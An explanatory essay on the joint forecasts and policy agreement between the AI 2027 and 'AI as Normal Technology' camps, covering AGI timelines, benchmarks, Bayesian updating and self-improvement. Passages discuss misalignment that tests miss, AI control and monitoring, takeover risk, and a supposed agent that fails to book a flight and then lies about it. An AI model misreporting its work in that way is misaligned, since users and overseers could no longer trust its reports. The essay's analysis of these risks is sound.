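
In a footnote, AI 2027 says that AI will become less normal as strong AGI approaches. It might stop being normal somewhat before the first such system exists, especially if a long time passes between AI that matches top people at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all jobs. AI 2027 therefore treats strong AGI as the latest point at which AI stops being normal.

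Strong AGI would make it much harder for displaced workers to find other work. By definition it learns and adapts at least as well as top people, so it would also be better than people at taking up new tasks. The normal technology authors agree that if someone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all," and that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In June 2025 Narayanan had told Kokotajlo that very powerful AI by the end of 2027 would prove his own view massively wrong. The joint statement extends that window to about 2035.

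Narayanan and Kapoor add the reservation that strong AGI would be a joint property of an AI system and its environment, so they do not think a laboratory could produce it by making language models larger. For example, a system might be able to learn an accountant's work only by spending months inside many firms, with real clients and people to correct its mistakes. Its capability would then depend partly on the firms' willingness to let it in, and the time this took would limit the pace of progress. If strong AGI developed gradually in this way, they think their framework could still be helpful, although they consider the end of that path too distant to foresee or plan for. The deadline is therefore essential to their concession, because strong AGI in 2033 would refute their view, but strong AGI in 2060, after decades of slow learning in workplaces, might not.

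It may also be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. The joint statement's definition reduces this problem, because employers would notice a system that did virtually everything their staff do for less money. But the two camps could still disagree about a system that did most jobs well and failed at a few.

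AI 2027 treats today's systems as early signs of strong AGI. It notes that major AI companies claim they will automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. It is less certain than the companies, but considers it more likely than not that this will happen within the next decade.

### High scores and missed flights

Both camps expect AI systems to outgrow most of the tests that researchers use to measure them. They say that a benchmark will "saturate", meaning that AI systems will match or beat expert humans on all of its tasks. The signatories name several benchmarks, which test very different things:

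| Benchmark | What the AI system has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very difficult questions that specialists wrote |
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported problems in real software projects |
| RE-Bench | Solve engineering problems from AI research |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests |
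| Terminal Bench | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer |
| ARC-AGI | Work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles or games |
| HCAST | Complete software tasks that METR has also timed people on |

The signatories believe that most existing benchmarks, and standard extensions of them, will saturate in the next few years. They also believe it is possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025. The second claim covers more benchmarks and gives a date, but the signatories only call that outcome possible.

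The signatories set a high bar for saturation. On each question, the AI system has to compete with a human expert in that field, such as a chemist on a chemistry question or a programmer on a software bug, under the benchmark's own grading rules. They also think a single system could beat the experts in all these fields, without its makers tuning a separate model for each test. They think this could happen on ARC-AGI too, including its third version, even though the benchmark's name suggests that a high score would be a sign of AGI.

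Narayanan and Kapoor accept all this but say these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they poorly measure the abilities they are meant to measure. They argue that an AI system could outdo every human on SWE-Bench and still be unable to replace software engineers.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues later explained why in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Researchers have to specify a benchmark task precisely and find a way to grade it automatically, and a company can then train its systems on tasks of that kind. Many SWE-Bench solutions that pass the automatic tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers. But benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. For example, a system may fail a task on a website only because the site asks it to prove it is human.

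Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. If that is still true in 2075, strong AGI as the statement defines it will not exist by then. They give no date for strong AGI in the text, but this forecast implies that they expect it after 2075, if at all.

The AI 2027 authors agree that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and usefulness but disagree about its size. They consider some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. They mainly need a test that predicts success in that field, because they expect the other skills to follow. Even if SWE-Bench is a poor guide to the future of most office jobs, RE-Bench could still be a good guide to the automation of AI research.

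The fourth point seems to point in the opposite direction. None of the signatories would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The same goes for shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings. They say AI may get high scores on benchmark versions of these tasks without consistently doing better than people in the real world.

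In a footnote in Asterisk, the signatories explain what they mean by "reliably". A human travel agent who hasn't been told that a customer prefers to leave later might book an early flight, but would not send the customer to London by accident. The signatories believe AI systems in 2029 may still sometimes fail spectacularly, for instance by getting lost in the website, booking nothing, and then lying that they had booked a flight.

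They attribute this mainly to a long tail of rare errors, which are hard to eliminate because each has a different cause. Small error rates also add up. If booking a flight takes twenty steps and a system gets each one right 99.5% of the time, about one booking in ten will go wrong. The signatories add that a system that is good on average can still sometimes behave far worse than any human would. They do not expect "thinking" models to remove such errors completely.

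The signatories expect AI to be reliable enough to help where a person can reasonably check its work. But they think it possible that even in 2029 nobody will be able to use AI where a rare failure would be unacceptable. A lawyer can read an AI system's draft before sending it, but nobody has time to review each decision of a system that must act within a second.

The two camps disagree about how long these flaws will last. AI 2027 considers it plausible that someone will fix them within five years (by about 2030) and probable within ten (by about 2035). AI as Normal Technology thinks it will likely take much longer. A failed booking in 2029 would fit both forecasts, but one in 2040 would count against AI 2027.

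The same point contains the statement's firmest prediction about strong AGI, that it will probably not arrive before 2029. The signatories write that in early 2029 the world will probably still look basically as it did in 2025. They expect AI systems to succeed at more and more tasks, but people will still do most of the work, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. The point's heading makes only the more cautious claim that strong AGI may not arrive this decade.

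Narayanan and Kapoor can agree to this easily, because they do not expect strong AGI any time soon. The AI 2027 authors agree "only barely". They still consider their 2027 scenario plausible, but faster than their median forecasts. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Asterisk attributes the changes to events since April and to improvements in their forecasting model.

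Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed in April that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. His median was then 2028, meaning he thought it at least as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. By November he had moved his forecast two years later and could agree, so the camps' agreement on this point depends partly on that change.

### At least as important as the internet

The signatories also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, though they admit that this is hard to state precisely. They list changes the internet brought, such as booking flights without a travel agent and making video calls across the world, and say that AI could transform life at least as much. They write that anyone who tried in 1990 to predict the internet's effects would have been right about some things and wrong about others, and would have missed whole categories of change.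 They do not propose a measure of importance, such as economic growth or hours of work, so this prediction is harder to check than the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow adoption to hold back AI's effects. But they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, just as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones, in the sense that machines now do vastly more physical work than the whole human population. On that measure, AI could do most of the world's thinking while most people still had jobs, because the total amount of thinking would have grown. They expect people to still have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

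This forecast is bolder than the word "normal" suggests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their expectations for AI's impact on labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. They add that only people inside the Silicon Valley bubble could consider them sceptics.

AI 2027 regards the internet comparison as obviously true but temporary. It predicts that AI on the scale of the internet will very rapidly give way to strong AGI, which it expects to be more important than any other technology ever developed. The two camps thus agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but disagree about how much more important it could become.

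### The same policies for different reasons

The other six points are about policy. The signatories hope that lawmakers will adopt measures that make sense whichever camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide, written while the joint statement was in progress, that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They wrote that even relatively easy measures would be a huge challenge in practice, and that if the two sides could not achieve those, there was little hope for the much more radical measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence prefer.

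The policy points begin with alignment. All five signatories say it is unsolved for current systems and that, on the current path, AI will continue to be misaligned, often in ways tests do not detect. They want more research on interpretability, on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, on supervising systems that are hard to check, and on how training carries over to new situations.

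Until such research succeeds, they say, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also want safeguards that work even if the alignment problem remains unsolved, but the two sides expect different things from these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, does not seem particularly hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough. They consider alignment helpful but think other safeguards can help manage the effects of AI.

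The AI 2027 authors agree about weaker systems, but they expect the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI. In its earlier reply to the essay, AI Futures Project listed six theses it disputed, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. A company that follows the joint advice could satisfy both camps today, but the AI 2027 authors would still consider it unprepared for strong AGI.

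In the seventh point, the signatories say that AI must not control critical systems, and they name data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. The heading has no time limit, but the text under it applies only to current AI. According to a footnote, the AI 2027 authors think it might make sense to hand important responsibilities to AI systems in the future, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. They add that nobody is close to that level of assurance.

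Narayanan and Kapoor make no such exception. AI as Normal Technology describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. The AI 2027 camp is thus more willing to consider giving AI systems authority one day, even though it is more afraid of an AI takeover. Letting a trustworthy system make decisions may bring great benefits if AI becomes far more capable than people, as AI 2027 predicts, but there is much less reason to do so if AI remains a tool.

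### Keeping AI development in view

The signatories next call for transparency, auditing and reporting, with no reservations from either camp. They want the law to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test systems regularly during training and again at the end, and developers should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. The signatories also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbours that protect independent researchers from punishment for testing a company's systems in good faith.

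The signatories say that governments should require companies to disclose information, at least about safety measures. This position is firmer than that of the workshop participants. Toner and colleagues report that participants generally supported more transparency but differed on whether disclosure should be voluntary or legally required. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already agreed on such laws in November 2024, each for his own reasons.

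The signatories also want governments to employ people who understand AI well enough to follow its progress and its spread through society. These staff could test models, especially for risks to national security. They could also help when someone other than the AI company has to defend against a new danger. For example, if an AI system finds weaknesses in hospital software, the hospitals and their suppliers have to fix them, and a government can help coordinate the work.

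The statement gives one shared reason for this, but the camps' other writings suggest that each has its own. *AI 2027* describes a company whose private systems are far ahead of anything the public has seen, so a government without its own experts would learn about them too late. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about effects that nobody can predict. In their guide, they call the technology predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly not even in the right direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They conclude that governments must be able to react quickly to surprises. A government office that measured only what AI can do would help with the danger in *AI 2027* but miss much of what concerns Narayanan and Kapoor.

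All five also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings immediate benefits and teaches people about the technology's strengths and weaknesses. It can also make society more resilient, as defenders learn to use AI against cyberattacks and other threats. However, they do not recommend pushing AI into everything as fast as possible.

This point is closest to the normal technology view. The statement does not give a separate reason for the AI 2027 side to support it, but the scenario suggests a possible one. Its most dangerous systems are those that a company uses internally and keeps from the public. Products in wide use at least show people what AI can do. The camps disagree about how much help diffusion needs. AI Futures Project had rejected the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think governments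 and firms have to work to remove the obstacles.

In the last point, the signatories warn against a secret intelligence explosion, or anything remotely similar. They write that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Carlini's employer) explicitly plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. AI 2027 predicts that this will rapidly increase capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold back progress. But all five signatories agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside the company could oversee it or coordinate a response.

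The signatories therefore want the public to learn quickly about the latest trends in capability, the rules that companies try to instil in their models, and the techniques companies use to align and control them. They also want companies to disclose safety incidents and the relevant test results. The AI 2027 authors need this information because they think an intelligence explosion is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor can support the same disclosures without expecting one, since the signatories agree that transparency is useful even if recursive self-improvement never happens.

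The final footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's guide on why they doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In the same quotation, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The admission is also in a footnote in the guide, next to a passage where they say that the AI community is nowhere near recursive self-improvement and that they had found many more unsolved research problems than they expected.

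## How can they agree about the next few years and not about the 2030s?

The five signatories largely agree about what the world will look like in 2028 but disagree sharply about 2038. These views are consistent because some of their joint predictions are worded in a way that commits neither camp to much. The firmer predictions cover years in which both camps think strong AGI probably won't exist yet, before their forecasts diverge.

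### Four forms of prediction

Both predictions are conditional: AI will be normal as long as strong AGI has not arrived, and strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. A conditional prediction can fail only when its condition holds, so nobody can refute the second one until strong AGI exists. It would be wrong if, say, such systems were in wide use in 2034 and most people still had the same jobs in an economy growing at its usual rate.

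The claim about the time before strong AGI is easier to test, because that time has already begun. It would be wrong if AI systems that still lacked important human abilities multiplied the speed of research, or left large numbers of workers with no other jobs to switch to. But AI 2027 expects AI to become less normal as strong AGI approaches, so people might not know for a while whether the prediction had failed or they were seeing an early sign of strong AGI.

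In other joint predictions, the signatories only call something possible. In Asterisk they say it is possible that all the benchmarks they list will be saturated by 2027 or 2028. They also say none of them would be "that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. No single observation can prove such a statement wrong, because possible things often don't happen. The statement implies some minimum probability, but the signatories don't say what it is. Kokotajlo had already run into this problem on Undark's podcast, where Narayanan turned out to mean perhaps 1% by "possible". Forecasters can also gain much more credit from such a claim than they can lose. Suppose "possible" means at least 20%, and a critic puts the chance at 1%. If the event happens, it favours the signatories by at least twenty to one. If it doesn't, and the signatories meant exactly 20%, the result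 favours the critic by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one.

The plain forecasts are the easiest to prove wrong. The signatories expect that most existing benchmarks will saturate in the next few years, that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 will look basically like 2025. They also write, without a "probably", that AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently by then. That is the easiest claim in the statement to refute because one clear case would be enough, although judges would first have to agree on what "independently" means. Strong AGI in 2028 would also be a bad miss, but "probably" allows for some misses.

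The signatories express different levels of confidence in their point about everyday tasks. They say that AI will "probably" still fail regularly at things people find simple. They then say only that a failed flight booking would not surprise them much, and that they "do not strongly predict" AI will consistently do better than people. An AI system that booked flights flawlessly in 2029 would count against the first claim but would be compatible with the two weaker ones.

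The prediction that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet sets only a lower bound, so the two camps can agree on it while disagreeing about how far AI will exceed that bound. It would be false only if AI mattered less than the internet, for instance by shrinking into a niche like cryptocurrency, which Narayanan and Kapoor rule out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. It would still be true if machines took over all work. The prediction also has no date, so its defenders could still say in 2035 that the effects are coming.

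### Two forecasts that look alike in 2027

Even the plain forecast about strong AGI allows large disagreement, because "probably not" covers every probability below 50%. The table shows two imaginary forecasters, one with a median in 2031 and another who gives strong AGI almost no chance before 2030.

| By the end of | Faster forecaster: chance that strong AGI exists | Slower forecaster: chance that strong AGI exists | Can both say "probably not yet"? |
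|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | under 1% | Yes |
| 2028 | 28% | under 1% | Yes |
| 2029 | 40% | 1% | Yes |
| 2031 | 55% | 2% | No |
| 2035 | 72% | 4% | No |
| 2040 | 82% | 7% | No |

Both groups' best guess for the end of 2027 is a world without strong AGI. Their best guesses differ only for dates by which the group expecting faster progress puts the probability of strong AGI above 50%. This difference can appear even if neither group changes its mind.

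The real forecasts have a similar shape. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about one chance in five that events move at least that fast. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His median at the time was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), so his probability rises from about 9% to 50% in four years. Narayanan's upper bound for 2030 was 1%. Their forecasts are therefore about eight percentage points apart at the end of 2026 and about fifty at the end of 2030.

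The agreement also depends on when the forecasts were made. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020. From December 2022 to January 2025 it was 2027, and with a median that early he could not have signed the joint predictions.

AI Futures Project also expects most of the disruption to come late in the process. Its December 2025 model forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone the group calls the automated coder and expects before strong AGI. Lifland's median for it was mid-2032. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, so most of the upheaval he predicts falls in the 2030s. Before that milestone, AI speeds up research much less in this model than in the group's earlier one. The new model's forecast for superhuman coding is five years later,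 and the group attributes about two of those years to this change. The newer model therefore fits the claim that AI is normal before strong AGI better than the *AI 2027* scenario does, in which research speeds up fourfold in March 2027.

Accelerating growth can look ordinary at first. If time horizons first double in four months and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if the doubling time stays at four months. Measurement error could hide that difference. After three years, the growth is more than two million-fold, compared with 512-fold. Kokotajlo fears that METR will have basically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer test tasks cost far more to build. Researchers might then be unable to tell steady growth from accelerating growth.

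Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on the shape of that curve, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They also say much less about the 2030s than the AI 2027 team, which forecasts much of the decade in detail. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, the AI 2027 team presses them about 2035 or 2045 and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give one, replying that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other side's worldview.

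Another explanation for their agreement about benchmarks is that people can expect the same scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point using Lifland and Erdil as examples. The article analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for 2025. Respondents who expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers forecast slightly less accurately than those who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only modest evidence about the two camps, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey mostly compares people who expect fast progress with people who expect very fast progress.

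### What an observer could learn by the end of 2029

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief when new evidence comes in. An observer starts with a probability for each view, called the prior. After an event, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability that the view had given to the event. Dividing each product by the sum of the products makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. For the normal technology view:

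new probability = (prior × chance of the event on the normal technology view) ÷ (the same product + the matching product for the AI 2027 view)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An observer starts by giving each view a 50% chance of being right. The probability that no strong AGI exists by the end of 2029 is 99% under the normal technology view, in line with Narayanan's bound, and 60% under the AI 2027 view. If none exists by then, the observer's belief in the normal technology view rises to (0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60), or about 62%.

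If strong AGI does arrive, the products are 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the observer's belief in the AI 2027 view rises to about 98%. This is a shift of 48 points, compared with only 12 if strong AGI doesn't arrive, because its absence was likely under both views.

If both views give an event a probability of 0.8, an observer who starts at 50% on each view stays there when it happens, because 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4 for both. Ten such events in a row would also leave the observer at 50%. If every joint prediction came true, the observer would have no reason to prefer one camp to the other, but would have reason to trust both more than people who had predicted something else.

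The 62% depends heavily on the assumed 0.60:

| Chance of no strong AGI by the end of 2029, on the AI 2027 view | Belief in the normal technology view if none arrives | Belief in the AI 2027 view if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 52% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 96% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.30 | 77% | 99% |

The right-hand column changes little because it depends mainly on the 0.99 probability that the normal technology view gives to strong AGI not arriving. If that probability were 0.90 and the 0.60 stayed the same, the arrival of strong AGI would raise belief in the AI 2027 view to 80% instead of 98%.

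No single row represents the whole AI 2027 camp, and its members have moved between rows. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That takes Kokotajlo's from December 2030 to around the middle of 2029, and Lifland's from the start of 2035 to around the middle of 2033. On Kokotajlo's new median, such AI still probably won't arrive before 2029, but it probably will by the end of that year. His figure for the left-hand column would now be below 0.5, so an uneventful 2029 would count against him more than it would have in January. Lifland's figure would still be above 0.5.

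In August 2026, AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts would now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The forecasts therefore no longer directly give the probability of strong AGI in the actual world. Suppose there is a 30% chance that regulation or a deliberate pause delays strong AGI past 2029. On the AI 2027 view, the chance of seeing none by then rises from 0.60 to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72, and its absence raises the observer's credence in the AI as Normal Technology view to 58% instead of 62%. An observer who knew that a law had held the companies back should learn even less from the absence.

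### Does the agreement have any content?

A critic could conclude that the camps have agreed on very little. Narayanan and Kapoor admit something similar about their own thesis, calling it a "very weak claim" in their guide and saying that many readers find it almost tautological. They think it is still worth stating because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview, but the joint statement can't be justified that way, since people from both sides signed it.

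The agreement may also be partly a matter of wording. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting a gradual path, over the next few decades, to something much like AGI that could replace people in much of what they do, and concludes that "normal" is then the wrong word. If that reading is right, the two camps may agree that AI is normal for now but mean quite different futures by the word.

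Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The objection is strongest against the claim that AI is normal before strong AGI. It is weaker against the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, because the signatories define strong AGI and give a year.

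The joint statement has substance because it conflicts with some of what people believe about AI. Before drafting it, Carlini (2025) asked his readers to forecast AI progress with ranges they were 90% sure of, and many gave ranges that were far too narrow. He saw the same overconfidence in people who say that AGI is coming and everyone will be unemployed, and in people who say that language models are a fad and will never do anything useful. The joint statement directly contradicts the fad view. It also makes it hard to argue that AI has stopped improving, since the signatories expect most benchmarks to saturate soon.

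The joint statement contradicts the faster forecasts of some leading AI companies, including Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's forecast to be clearly falsified by mid-2027, though it notes that it is unclear how probable Anthropic considers its own prediction. Half of the respondents in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected human-level machines by 2030, but most of them could have signed the joint statement, because it rules out strong AGI only before 2029. The statement therefore mainly contradicts people who expect strong AGI in 2027 or 2028, as Kokotajlo did until 2025.

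The other defence is that the agreement supports common policies. Whether a policy makes sense depends on the burden it imposes as well as the probability of the danger, so people with very different probabilities can still support the same policy. Suppose, again for illustration, that strong AGI by the end of 2029 would cause 200 units of damage without some precaution. Someone who gives it a 40% chance expects the precaution to prevent 80 units of damage, while someone who gives it 1% expects it to prevent 2. Both should support the precaution if its burden is equivalent to 1 unit of damage, but only the more worried person should if its burden is equivalent to 20. Laws that require companies to disclose their safety measures plausibly impose a small enough burden for both camps, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor think that transparency helps against other harms too. A halt to AI development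 would impose a far larger burden, so whether someone should support it would depend on whether they put the probability at 1% or 40%.

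## What do the two camps still disagree about?

The two camps share many near-term forecasts and policies, but they disagree about how AI changes the world. The main arguments are in two texts from 2025. Scott Alexander wrote AI Futures Project's reply to the normal technology essay that summer, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose to answer only parts of it in September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought Alexander's cruxes, the questions whose answers would change his overall view, were quite different from their own.

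### Self-improvement is a crux for one side

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and complains that AI as Normal Technology treats it as a side issue. AI Futures Project replies that this process would produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter. Regulators may be slow and factories hard to refit, but it argues that a company with superintelligence could use it to work on those problems too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

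Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up." Self-improvement would speed up invention, the first of their four stages, but would leave the external limits on the other three largely unchanged.

Suppose a company's AI systems became a hundred times better at designing drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that patients still need time to respond to a drug and that a regulator still has to approve it. Alexander would ask whether such systems could also design shorter trials or persuade the regulator. Each side focuses on a step that the other considers secondary, so their replies often fail to address each other's arguments.

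AI self-improvement matters somewhat more to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast than they suggest. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, which makes it at least a partial crux. It matters far more to the AI 2027 side. Kokotajlo said in June 2025 that he would perhaps agree with Narayanan if AI never properly took over AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the loop would run as fast as Alexander expects. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they see little sign that new ideas replace old ones any faster. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Alexander accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could anything else, but replies that the best measures of algorithmic progress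 still show the field moving very quickly. Neither side discusses whether thousands of copies of one AI system would explore more ideas than human researchers do or concentrate on the same ones.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason for doubt. In the simplest model of self-improvement, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. The paper points out that extra researchers help only if they can work at the same time. Ten week-long experiments that must be done in order take ten weeks, whether a project has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. In the past, a shortage of researchers and other inputs usually slowed progress more than this limit did, but that could change if automation made them plentiful. Because the limit is inside the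 research process, it could slow the loop even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the obstacles outside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide treated self-improvement as remote, but others describe steady progress towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming.

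In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues acknowledged "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They did so while criticising Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. The two camps therefore agree more about what agents can do than they did in 2025, but this does not affect the main argument about limits outside the system.

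### How much experience does a learner need?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of an external limit is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind game-playing system, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Its training took three hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. A similar process of trial and improvement took over two decades for self-driving cars, because developers could not run millions of trials on real roads, where a crash can kill someone.

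Some problems also become apparent only after a system is deployed. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, upsetting the neighbours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar difficulties in office work, where much of what people know about their jobs is not written down. A system might have to learn this unwritten knowledge separately in each firm, and privacy rules might stop firms from pooling their data. New social knowledge is even harder to acquire, because finding out whether an economic policy works may require trying it on people.

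Alexander counters that a teenager who practises now and then can learn to drive within months, and that some drive tolerably after only ten to twenty hours. Teenagers could not do this if the world set a strict speed limit on learning to drive. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference between people and AI to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example, and sees no reason why AI could not match or overtake people in this. People differ enormously in how much explanation they need, and ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day from which a more efficient system could learn about society.

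A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected, in a comment under the reply, that the teenager may not be starting from nothing. To turn right on a motorcycle, a rider briefly steers left, yet most students do this correctly without being told. The reader suspects that evolution gave people most of the skill and that lessons only teach them to apply it to a new machine. The teenager's twenty hours would then leave out millions of years of evolution. This weakens the comparison, although a company could try to give AI a similar head start by training it on other tasks first.

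Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. They suspect that efficient learning may not be a single problem with a single solution. If they are right, data efficiency will improve one field at a time, and Alexander's steady rise past the human level becomes less likely.

Learning a skill and proving it safe are separate problems, though both sides also tend to treat them as one. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car fails seriously less than once per million miles. If failures happen at random at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The company therefore needs about three million miles without a failure, whether the car learned to drive in twenty hours or twenty years. Society lets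 teenagers drive after a short test partly because it has long experience of how human drivers behave.

Data efficiency therefore addresses the part of the argument about learning. It is a weaker answer where people demand a long record of safe use, or where results take years to appear, as with a disease that takes five years to return. Alexander's side could reply that better simulations or a better understanding of AI systems would reduce the need for such records. The dispute would then be about whether regulators and customers accept these substitutes.

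### Do cautious institutions or eager users set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their evidence for slow adoption from about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to notice in advance. For example, the makers of a tool for predicting sepsis trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool could use that information in testing but would not have it when a hospital needed a warning.

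Alexander thinks these examples reflect the 2010s and no longer apply. A hospital had to buy such a tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, so even the boldest hospital moved carefully. Now a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anybody. Alexander therefore expects the most aggressive users to set the pace of adoption. The AI Futures Project's reply cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. Its developer soon put it back online, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

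Each side has survey figures in its favour, but they count different things:

| Group | Figure | What it counts | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% | Have used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
| Doctors | about 12% in 2024, up from 11% in 2023 | Ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* |
| Legal professionals | 79%, up from 19% a year earlier | Use AI | AI Futures Project |
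| Programmers | 62% | Use AI to help write code | AI Futures Project |
| Government employees | 51% | Use AI daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |

The two figures for doctors show the problem, because they come from different surveys and "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a fact to choosing a treatment. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say most tasks are mundane even in dangerous professions, and a majority of doctors "using AI" includes those who use it to transcribe notes. They also dispute a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million. Alexander anticipates some of these objections, saying time spent is a poor measure of importance because one short session with a chatbot could shape a country's tariffs.

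The history of self-driving cars is also evidence against the idea that the boldest companies win. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause this outcome. But they offer social media as a contrary case, because social harms are hard to trace to one company's algorithm, so companies there had less reason to be careful. This suggests that cautious companies are more likely to win where victims can tell who harmed them, though a few car companies are too small a sample to establish more than that.

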